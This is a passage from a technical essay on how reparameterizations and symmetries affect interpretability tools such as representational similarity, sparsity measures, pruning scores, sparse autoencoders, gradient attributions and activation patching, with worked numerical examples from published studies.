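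Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) can't distinguish between two layers if each has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and its activations for those inputs are linearly independent. A linear map can then turn one layer's activations into the other's, and CCA ignores differences that such a map can remove. For example, it would give a perfect score to any two such layers of width 4,096 compared on 1,000 inputs.

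Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced CKA to compare representations in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They found that CKA matched corresponding layers of convolutional networks trained from different random starts, while CCA, SVCCA and linear regression did not. This suggests that training tends to produce similar Euclidean geometry, at least in networks with the same architecture and data, but it doesn't show that the function requires that geometry.

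*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions a further reason not to ignore all linear maps, which is that batch normalization applies one and this changes the network's behaviour. However, the behaviour stays the same if later weights compensate for the map, and comparing activations can't show whether they do.

### Equal functions with different geometry

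Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much the hidden activations of a two-layer linear network can vary without changing the function it computes. The network computes W₂W₁x, with no nonlinearity between the layers, so W₁ can apply any invertible linear map to the hidden activations and W₂ can undo it. The activations can therefore take almost any arrangement. In a task about a hierarchy of items, Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. The network's similarity table had a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy.

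This freedom disappears if we keep only the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights. Their hidden activations differ only by rotations and reflections, so the similarity table is unique. The same holds if we minimize the size of the hidden activations plus that of the second layer's weights.

Braun and colleagues also asked which practical demands would favour these solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Noise in W₂ is multiplied by the hidden activations and noise in W₁ by W₂, so a robust network has to keep both the activations and W₂ small. Robustness to input noise and good generalization don't favour these solutions, since both depend only on the function. Robustness to weight noise is Euclidean flatness again. We can't use it to judge how well the function generalizes, but it selects one geometry among the many that compute that function.

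*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ReLU network's activations can also change while its function stays the same, although networks with a nonlinearity allow fewer maps than linear networks. For networks with one hidden layer, the paper proves that a broad class of symmetries affects the activations in only three ways: adding features, duplicating them and scaling them.

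Suppose two ReLU neurons represent three inputs as (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second input's representation has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two.

- **Scaling:** if we multiply the first neuron's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the cosines become 0.995 and 0.10. The second input now looks almost identical to the first.
- **Duplication:** splitting the first neuron into 100 copies that share its outgoing weight gives the same two cosines.
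- **Addition:** a third neuron with no outgoing weights has no effect on the output. If its activation is 10 on the first and third inputs and 0 on the second, the cosine between the first and third rises from 0 to 0.99.

A similarity score can't establish whether two networks compute the same function. Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six solutions with two ReLU neurons, which fell into two families that compute different functions but all solve the task. By applying symmetries to larger networks, the researchers constructed pairs that compute the same function but have almost uncorrelated similarity tables, and pairs that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones.

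Minimizing the weight norm again makes the geometry unique, under conditions that Theiss and colleagues give. In the two-weight network, for example, the norm is smallest when both weights have the same size, which fixes the scale. If we split the neuron into copies and balance each one, their contributions to the similarity table add up to that of the original, so duplication doesn't change the table. Minimizing the norm also removes unused neurons, because they add to the norm without affecting the function. In the resulting table, each feature is weighted by how much it contributes to the function.

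Weight decay pushes networks towards such solutions, but training may stop well before reaching one. Training with weight decay therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's similarity table reflects its computation.

### Do different models share representations?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) holds that different models are converging on a shared representation of the world. Yao and colleagues argue that its truth depends on which differences we ignore. Almost any two models agree if we compare them on few inputs and ignore every difference that an invertible linear map can remove. If we ignore only rotations, models with different widths and training objectives almost never agree. The usual tests compare nearest neighbours or similarity tables, so they ignore rotation and uniform scaling. Convergence on these scores is evidence about the geometry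 that training favours, and the function a network computes doesn't by itself imply that geometry.

Fitting a linear map on some inputs and testing it on others avoids the problem with small samples. The monitor transfer from Qwen to Mistral works this way, so it supports the weaker claim that some properties linearly readable in one model are also linearly readable in the other. But this claim doesn't depend on the inner product. *Beyond the Black Box*, a 2026 survey, describes a theoretical counterpart, an "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all models with the same output distribution or in none.

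*Polymorphism Is Rotation* reports a stronger match between nine copies of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An autoencoder trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant would. After the researchers fitted a single rotation between the two copies, the autoencoder did almost as well as on its own copy, and the share of variance explained fell by at most 0.025. So these models share linearly readable information and, to a good approximation, Euclidean geometry. Steering vectors transferred less reliably, and did so cleanly only where shared output weights fixed their direction.

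The same experiment gives a reason to distrust high cosines between dictionaries. Before any rotation, 98% of the dictionary directions in one copy had a counterpart in the other with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best match was above 0.9. Earlier work had treated such numbers as proof that models learn the same features. But if a random rotation separates the two copies, their dictionaries shouldn't match until it is corrected for. In 512 dimensions, the best match among 16,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.2. The high values may instead come from how the autoencoders were set up, for example from similar starting directions that training barely changed. Testing whether one model's dictionary reconstructs the other's activations is more informative, because similarity between the dictionaries isn't enough to pass that test.

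## Sparsity of weights, activations and features

A list of numbers is sparse if a few entries are large and the rest are zero or nearly zero. Sparse networks can take less compute to run, and they seem easier to understand because they have fewer parts to explain. But the entries depend on the choice of coordinates, so two versions of a network that compute the same function can differ in how sparse they are.

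### Measures of sparsity

The simplest measure counts the nonzero entries. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values, and the L1/L2 ratio divides this sum by the vector's ordinary length. The Gini index comes from the study of unequal wealth. It is 0 when all entries have the same size and close to 1 when one entry out of many holds everything. With the N absolute values sorted from smallest to largest as c₁, …, c_N and their sum written as s, it is

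G = 1 − 2 Σ (c_k/s) · (N − k + ½)/N

Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Its length stays 1, but all four measures change.

| Measure | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | Rescaling all entries together | Rescaling each entry separately | Reordering | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero entries | 1 | 2 | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
| L1 norm | 1 | 1.41 | Changes | Can change | Same | Can change |
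| L1/L2 ratio | 1 | 1.41 | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Gini index | 0.5 | 0 | Same | Can change | Same | Can change |

No formula can make sparsity invariant under rotation. Any vector can be rotated into any other of the same length, so a measure that ignores rotation depends only on length and gives (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) the same value. Rescaling each entry by its own positive factor is almost as restrictive, because a measure that ignores it can use only the signs of the entries and the positions of the zeros. In the two-weight network, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their Gini indices are 0 and 0.49.

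*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index meets all six. One criterion is that adding zeros to a list should make it sparser. This is reasonable for signals, but in a network it means that adding unused neurons raises the sparsity without changing the function. Going from (1, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 0) raises the Gini index from 0 to 0.5. Hurley and Rickard also object to counting nonzero entries, since a tiny value counts as much as a large one and a little noise makes every entry nonzero. Counting only entries above a threshold avoids this, but the count then depends on the scale of the entries.

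The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. It is a more robust measure of simplicity than the number of nonzero entries because invertible linear maps preserve it. For example, the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0]] has one nonzero entry and rank 1. Rotating its input and output by 45 degrees gives [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], which has four nonzero entries but still has rank 1. Similarly, the number of terms in the polynomial probes of *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* depends on the coordinates. The probe x₁x₂ has one term, but in the rotated coordinates u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 it becomes ½u² − ½v², which has two terms and is still a single product of two linear scores.

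### Pruning by magnitude and by path

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and magnitude pruning chooses the weights with the smallest absolute values. *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates how this choice depends on the units of the inputs, using a linear model whose two weights are 10 and 0.1. If we measure the second input in kilometres instead of metres, its weight becomes 100, and magnitude pruning removes the first weight instead of the second.

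Hidden neurons have no natural units at all. Take the network

f(x) = 2 · ReLU(2x) + 1 · ReLU(x)

The network 2 · ReLU(2x) + 1 · ReLU(x) outputs 5 at x = 1, with 4 coming from the first neuron. Removing either of the smallest weights, both 1, switches off the second neuron and leaves 4. But we can also write the same function as 20 · ReLU(0.2x) + 1 · ReLU(x). The smallest weight is now 0.2, and removing it switches off the first neuron and leaves 1.

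In *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) propose a score for each weight that doesn't change when neurons are rescaled. A path runs from an input, or from a neuron's bias, through the layers to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one factor of this product by c and divides the next by c, so the value stays the same. A weight's score is the sum of the absolute values of all paths through it. In the example, both weights of the first neuron score 4 and both weights of the second score 1, in either version of the network. Removing a set of weights changes the output by at most the sum of their scores multiplied by the larger of 1 and the largest input entry.

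Gonon and colleagues pruned an 18-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and retrained it. At the scales that training had produced, pruning by path score and pruning by magnitude gave the same test accuracy when between 10% and 80% of the weights were removed. After the neurons were randomly rescaled, path scores still selected the same weights because they are invariant to rescaling, but magnitude pruning selected different ones and its accuracy dropped sharply.

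The method doesn't cover attention, and path scores can change when we rewrite the architecture. If we split the first neuron of the example into five equal copies, each has an outgoing weight of 0.4 and a path value of 0.8. Path pruning would then remove a copy of the more important neuron before removing any of the second neuron's weights, which still score 1.

The same difficulty arises when researchers remove whole neurons whose activations vary little. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling each neuron separately can put a ranking by variance in any order. Multiplying each variance by the squared length of the neuron's outgoing weights fixes this. A neuron with variance 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 scores 4. If its activation grows tenfold and its outgoing weight shrinks to 0.1 to compensate, it scores 400 × 0.01 = 4.

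Transformers also allow rotations that leave the output unchanged, and these can make a model easier to prune. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rotates the residual stream and the value vectors, training the rotations to concentrate importance on as few weights as possible, and then prunes as usual. In one test, the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 3 model was pruned so that two of every four weights were zero. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 8.1 points without the rotations and by 3.4 points with them. The damage done by a given level of sparsity therefore depends on the parameterization as well as the function. The two pruned models aren't entirely comparable, though, because each layer has its own rotation and the rotated model has to keep extra matrices between layers.

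Gu and colleagues say that rotation preserves a layer's total importance, but it can change the total for one of the scores they use, the squared weight times the summed squares of its input. For example, with weights (1, 0) and two uncorrelated inputs whose summed squares are 4 and 1, the scores add up to 4. After a 45-degree rotation, both squared weights are 0.5 and both summed squares are 2.5, so the total is 2.5.

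*La RoSA* (2025) uses the same freedom for activations, rotating them before setting small entries to zero.

### When a small share of the weights matters

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a language model's weights greatly reduces its harmful answers, even under attacks that bypass its refusals. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. They choose weights that a gradient-based score marks as important for harmful answers, and leave out those that matter for ordinary tasks. Most other abilities survive, although the pruned models follow instructions less well and refuse too often.

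The experiment shows that a small change to the stored weights is enough to disable the behaviour. It doesn't show that these weights produce the behaviour by themselves, and Orgad and colleagues point out that zeroing all the other weights makes the model collapse. It also doesn't show that the behaviour would depend on a small share of the weights in every equivalent copy of the model, because that share depends on the coordinates. The effect of the edit is covariant, so if we rotate the residual stream, we can translate the edit exactly and the edited model will behave as before. But the translated edit changes many more weights, just as one nonzero entry became four in the matrix example.

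Editing the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect, so the result depends on more than the number of weights edited. The method also failed to separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same coordinates, so it doesn't isolate every ability. Editing weights selected using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. This finding holds in any coordinates because it concerns the edited model's behaviour. A further test would be to rotate the model at random, repeat the selection, and see how many weights the method then needs.

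### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of units

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation x by a sum of dictionary vectors dᵢ with coefficients fᵢ ≥ 0, most of which are zero. A common training loss, leaving out the bias, is

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where λ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. An exact sparse code survives any invertible linear map A. If x = 3d₁ + 2d₇, then Ax = 3(Ad₁) + 2(Ad₇), so the same two features are active with the same coefficients.

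A sparse autoencoder's trained optimum generally doesn't survive a change of coordinates, because the squared error assumes a metric. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for each axis but can use only one at a time. For the activation (3, 2), the first feature gives the smaller error, 4. If we multiply the second coordinate by ten, the activation becomes (3, 20), and the second feature gives the smaller error, 9.

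The L1 penalty adds a second dependence on scale. With a single dictionary vector of length 1, the best coefficient for an activation of size x is x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. For λ = 1, an activation of 1 gets a coefficient of 0.5. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this underestimate shrinkage. An activation of 0.4 gets a coefficient of zero, so the feature disappears. If we rescale the same activation to 4 and leave λ unchanged, the feature returns with a coefficient of 3.5.

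Rotations don't cause this problem, because they preserve the squared error and the penalty applies only to the coefficients. Multiplying every activation by the same factor has the same effect as dividing λ by that factor, so it can change which features appear. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, studied a neuron in an image classifier that responds to curves in two different orientations. The autoencoder split it into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. As λ increased, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features grew stronger.

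The autoencoder also has a rescaling symmetry. Dividing a coefficient by 10 and multiplying its dictionary vector by 10 leaves the reconstruction and the number of active features unchanged, but cuts that feature's penalty by a factor of 10. Training could repeat this rescaling until the penalty almost vanished. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every dictionary vector at 1. Gorton instead leaves the lengths free and multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its vector. The penalty is then λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, in which the factors of 10 cancel.

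Both solutions remove the autoencoder's internal symmetry, but they use the Euclidean length of the dictionary vectors, so they still depend on the coordinates of x. If we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by ten, the dictionary vector (1, 0) becomes (10, 0). With the same coefficient, the penalty on its feature is ten times as large, while the penalty on a feature along the second axis is unchanged.

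Whitening changes the coordinates deliberately. It rotates and rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have the same variance in every direction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained autoencoders on two language models with and without whitening. These are their averages for autoencoders with an L1 penalty:

| Measure | Ordinary | Whitened |
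|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Accuracy of probes that use a single feature | 0.757 | 0.812 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 |
| Targeted removal of one class | 0.021 | 0.098 |

Whitening the activations made the reconstructions worse but improved the interpretability scores. For TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest coefficients, only probe accuracy improved clearly. Whitening is invertible, so the activations carried the same information before and after it.

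Whitening can also make the optimum invariant. If an invertible linear map relates two sets of activations, their whitened versions differ only by a rotation, which makes no difference to the autoencoder. Sarawatula and Klindt don't get full invariance, because they undo the whitening before computing the reconstruction error. Full invariance wouldn't by itself justify whitening, which gives every direction equal weight even though, as they acknowledge, some directions may contain only noise.

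### Features that change with the random seed

Even in fixed coordinates, training doesn't determine all the features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, in the same order, varying only the starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a dictionary vector whose cosine similarity with the feature's own vector was at least 0.7.

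About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. A random direction's best match among 16,384 others in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.14, so chance can't explain the stable features. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty and a similar number of active features had only 0.3% unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

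The unstable features were active less often and responded more to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing four times as many of them, to make up for their rarity, still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones.

Unstable features from different runs occupied similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs recover the same region of activation space but divide it along different axes. They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run.

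The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear, because the unstable features had an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the layer's. Two 460-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space must share at least 152 dimensions, so some of the agreement is unavoidable. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises from a choice of axes.

### Does sparse mean interpretable?

The case for reading meaning into sparse features rests on four premises:

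1. Each input involves only a few of the many concepts that a model knows.
2. The model represents each concept as a direction and adds up the directions of the concepts that are present.
3. The sparsest description of the activations recovers those directions.
4. A feature that people can describe has the role in the model that the description suggests.

The assumption that few concepts are present at once is plausible for concepts like French words or quotation marks, but less so for a behaviour such as reasoning, which can take many forms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified model that an L1 penalty keeps a fixed cue and suppresses variation spread over many directions. For example, with λ = 0.2, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by 0.1, stopping at zero. A cue of size 1, such as the word "wait",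 keeps a coefficient of 0.9. A component of the same total size spread evenly over 400 directions has coefficients of 0.05, which all drop to zero.

Sparsity is also not guaranteed to recover the right directions. In a two-dimensional simulation, Sarawatula and Klindt found that the sparsest solution missed the true features until they whitened the data. Sparsity also failed for the features confined to a plane in the experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, where more runs wouldn't settle which axes are correct.

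The fourth premise has the most direct evidence against it. Ma and colleagues selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Between 45% and 90% of these features became active when they inserted a few associated words into non-reasoning text. For the remaining features, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature passed all the tests. Reasoning may still be represented across many features, but these results undermine the practice of naming a feature after the texts that activate it. Automated descriptions have a similar weakness. Gerasimov and colleagues found that features from a randomly initialized GPT-2 could also get high description scores. Those features rarely reappeared across seeds, so checking their stability revealed a problem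 that the description scores didn't.

Sparsity is best defended as a hypothesis about which coordinates are right, rather than as a fact about the coordinates we happen to have. Most data have no sparse description. For example, points from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction have the same distribution after any rotation, so no choice of axes makes them sparse. Finding a sparse description of a model's activations is therefore a real discovery about them. Sparsity can even be invariant. For a dictionary of fixed size, the smallest average number of active features that reproduces the activations exactly is the same after any invertible linear map. The size has to be fixed because a dictionary with one vector per activation would need only one active feature each time.

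Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue more modestly that a faithful, sparse and interpretable description would be useful even if the theory of superposition behind it were false. This is reasonable, but it makes faithfulness and interpretability separate requirements, which sparsity alone can't establish.

### Networks trained with sparse weights

Developers can force a network to be sparse in its own coordinates during training, instead of searching for sparse coordinates afterward. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This is magnitude pruning, which depends on the choice of coordinates, but that dependence is less of a problem here because the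 network learns under the sparsity constraint from the start.

Zero also has a special role in the architecture. At many points, the model keeps only the largest quarter of the activations and sets the rest to zero. Rotating the activations before such a step would change which ones it keeps, so rotation is no longer a symmetry there. The models use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm because subtracting the mean would turn zeros into other values. RMSNorm's scale weights can also be merged into the next matrix without adding nonzero entries. The design therefore gives the activations a privileged basis, as a ReLU layer does.

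For 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest part of each model that could still do the task. In the sparse models, these parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in dense models with the same training loss. The comparison uses the dense models' stored coordinates, so the gap might be smaller in other coordinates. In one sparse model, the part that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 9 connections.

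Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether people can understand single weights in weight-sparse transformers. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for where the weight matters. They restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, apply to at most half of the text, and keep working on new text.

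| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so the difference in their percentages is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights more meaningful. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still fail the test. The low percentages for dense models show only that single stored weights are the wrong units for explaining those models, and other units might work better.

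Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. But researchers can use a sparse model to form hypotheses about a dense one. In one of the sparse models, the part that tracks nested brackets averages a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models.

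## Importance scores and circuits

Pruning or explaining a network requires deciding which of its parts matter. Magnitude pruning uses the size of the weights, which depends on the coordinates. Many other methods use gradients, because a weight seems to matter if a small change to it would change the loss a lot. A gradient reflects how the rest of the network uses the weight, but it also depends on the weight's unit, which determines what counts as a small change.

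### Gradients under rescaling

Take an attention head with a single query weight q and a single key weight k. The head uses them only through their product, so the loss is some function L(qk), and the chain rule gives

∂L/∂q = k · L′(qk) and ∂L/∂k = q · L′(qk)

If we multiply q by c and divide k by c, their product and L′ stay the same. This divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. The same holds for full query and key matrices, even with rotary position embeddings, although heads that share a key matrix must use the same c.

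Suppose we score each head by the combined length of its query and key gradients. Head A has gradients of size 1 and 1, so it scores 1.41. Head B has gradients of size 2 and 2, so it scores 2.83. If we multiply head A's query weights by 10 and divide its key weights by 10, its gradients become 0.1 and 10, and its score rises to 10.0. Head A now ranks first, although no output has changed.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads. If a head's gradients have sizes g_q and g_k, its score S after rescaling satisfies

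S(c)² = g_q²/c² + g_k²c²

A head's smallest possible score is √(2g_q g_k), and its score has no upper limit. To put the heads in a chosen order, we can pick target scores in that order, each above its own head's minimum, and solve for c in each head. The proof assumes that both gradients are non-zero and that each head has its own c.

### An audit of gradient-based decisions

The theorem doesn't tell us how much this matters in practice, so Kim also proposes an audit:

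1. Rewrite a trained model with an exact symmetry.
2. Compare the outputs of the two versions. If they differ by more than rounding error, the audit is invalid.
3. Compute the scores in both versions and compare the rankings.
4. Compare the decisions that follow from the scores, such as which heads to prune.
5. Repeat the comparison with a score designed to be invariant.

In 66 audits of attention layers in text classifiers, rescaling the parameters changed no predicted labels, but the original and rescaled versions shared a median of only one of their three top-ranked heads. Rescaling also affected private training, which limits the influence of each example by shrinking its gradient if it is above a threshold. For a median of 20.8% of examples, rescaling changed whether the gradient was shrunk.

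The largest effect on accuracy in 14 pruning tests came when Kim tested ELECTRA, a language model, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Pruning the 15% of heads with the lowest scores removed 22 heads from each version, and four of the 22 differed between versions. After pruning, the original version was 50.92% accurate, which is close to guessing, and the rescaled version was 94.84% accurate. With mild rescaling, the gap was 17.9 percentage points on a paraphrase task but less than one point on the film reviews.

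Most of these disagreements come from deliberate rescaling. In the eight public models Kim checked, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. However, some compression tools rescale weights before anyone computes a gradient, for example to even out the ranges of neighbouring layers.

| Score for a head | Rescaling query against key | Any invertible map between query and key |
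|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Size of the weights times size of the gradient, for each matrix | Same | Can change |
| Size of the gradient after giving both matrices equal norms | Same | Can change |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the query–key product, along changes that keep its rank | Same | Same |
| Change in the output when the head is removed | Same | Same |

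Multiplying the gradient by the weights works here, as in the flatness measures, because q · ∂L/∂q equals qk · L′, which depends only on the product qk. In Kim's 66 audits, this score, the balanced gradient and removal of the head all selected the same top three heads in both versions. The gradient with respect to the product is the most general of the gradient scores, and with single weights it is the size of L′. But it still uses the Euclidean length of the product matrix. If we double one of the normalization's scale weights and halve the matching row of every matrix applied to its output, the function stays the same but this score can change.

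The audit's criticism doesn't apply to every pruning method that uses gradients. Some well-known methods take the derivative with respect to a mask that multiplies a head's whole output, and others multiply activations by their gradients. Kim notes that the rescaling cancels in such products. An invariant score isn't necessarily useful, because although pruning removes the same heads from both versions of a model after balancing, they may be the wrong ones to remove.

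### Attributions to the input

Gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function. In the two-weight network, the derivative of the output with respect to a positive x is ab, which is 1 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds on this. It attributes to input i the amount

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from b to x)

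where b is a baseline such as an all-black image. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). One of the method's axioms is implementation invariance, which requires two networks with the same function to get the same attributions.

Attributions can still depend on how we encode the input. Suppose a network outputs 2x for a temperature x in degrees Celsius. If we switch to kelvins, the first layer can subtract 273 to compensate. At 20 °C, both versions output 40 and both gradients are 2. But with a baseline of zero, the attribution is 40 in Celsius and 586 in kelvins, because zero kelvins is absolute zero. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans et al., 2019) showed that some attribution methods also give different results for images when a constant is added to every pixel and the first layer corrects for it.

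Moving the baseline to 273 K solves the problem for shifts and changes of unit, so attributions are covariant under them. For nonlinear codings, moving the baseline isn't enough, because a straight line in one coding is a curve in the other. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), each input gets an attribution of ½. If we store the square root of x₂ instead, the baseline and the output stay the same, but the attributions become ⅓ and ⅔.

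### Jacobians at different depths

Researchers also take derivatives between internal layers. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses a "Jacobian lens", which averages the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer ℓ into a matrix J_ℓ. Multiplying an activation h_ℓ by J_ℓ and applying the model's final normalization and readout ranks the tokens that the activation promotes. A large J_ℓ might also seem to mean that layer ℓ strongly influences the output.

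Mazaheri rejects this inference. For any positive factors a_ℓ, there is a network that computes the same function but has the stream a_ℓh_ℓ at layer ℓ, and its Jacobian there is J_ℓ multiplied by a_final/a_ℓ. Suppose the norm of the Jacobian is 4 at layer 10 and 2 at layer 20. Multiplying the stream by 8 at layer 10 alone reduces the norm there to 0.5, which reverses the order. The factor has to vary with depth, because a uniform factor cancels in a_final/a_ℓ.

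This argument uses reparameterizations that go beyond the symmetries of an ordinary transformer. Each layer normally adds its output to the residual stream without rescaling what is already there, so rescaling one depth relative to another requires an extra factor on the residual connection, which changes the architecture. The known symmetries of the stream itself are rotations and uniform scaling, which leave the norm of J_ℓ unchanged. A comparison of Jacobian norms can therefore be consistent within the standard architecture, but it isn't a property of the function.

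Even the rewriting leaves the lens's token ranking unchanged, because it changes the product J_ℓh_ℓ only by the factor a_final, which the final normalization removes. Mazaheri therefore measures how visible a concept is by its token's percentile rank in the vocabulary, the logarithm of the token's rank, and the token's log-probability compared with that of control tokens.

These measures are all invariant, but they can lead to different conclusions. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, moving a token from rank 25 to rank 1 changes its percentile by 0.0001. Mazaheri copied activations between runs to find the depth at which information about a passage's language reaches the position where the model answers. The effect at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at shallower layers outside the critical window when measured by log rank, but only 1.1 to 2.7 times when measured by percentile.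 Three components changed visibility by nearly the same amount, but their effects on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4, so visibility is also a poor guide to what the model uses.

### What a circuit presupposes

Scores rank parts one at a time, while a circuit is a set of connected parts that supposedly carries out a particular computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a research programme that Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, and lists later circuits for tasks such as modular arithmetic. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that contains at least one path from an input to an output.

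To draw this graph, we first have to decide what the nodes are. Take a linear network that copies two inputs to two outputs through two hidden coordinates. With h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂, it consists of two separate circuits with two edges each. Setting h₁ to zero sets the first output to zero and leaves the second unchanged. If we rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, up to sign. The network still copies its inputs, but all eight possible edges now have nonzero weights. For the input (3, 1), setting the first hidden coordinate to zero now changes both outputs, from (3, 1) to (1, −1).

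This rotation isn't possible with ReLU neurons, and it doesn't affect whole heads or layers because they don't single out any coordinates. If we replace a head's entire output with its output on another input, the result is the same in every basis. Setting the output to zero is less robust. In a model with bias terms, we can add a constant to a head's values and subtract its effect from the layer's output bias without changing the function, because the attention weights sum to one. But setting the head's output to zero now also removes the constant. Reparameterization can also change the number of heads, since we can split a head's output matrix between two heads with identical query, key and value matrices, just as we can split a neuron's outgoing weights between copies of it.

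### Patching along a direction

Activation patching runs a model on one input while replacing part of its activations with values from another input. If the output changes accordingly, researchers conclude that this part carries the relevant information. To patch only along a direction v of length 1, they replace h with h + (v · h′ − v · h)v, where h is the activation on the first input and h′ is the activation on the other.

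Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their example is a linear network with three hidden coordinates:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output y always equals x. The first coordinate varies but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third passes the input on. But patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which doesn't involve the third coordinate, also works, because it adds a difference in the first coordinate to the second. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

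It seems natural to call the third coordinate the real path and the diagonal direction an illusion. However, Makelov and colleagues point out that a rotation makes them change places. With suitable axes, the same network is

h = (−1.22x, 0, 0.71x) and y = 1.73h₂ + 1.41h₃

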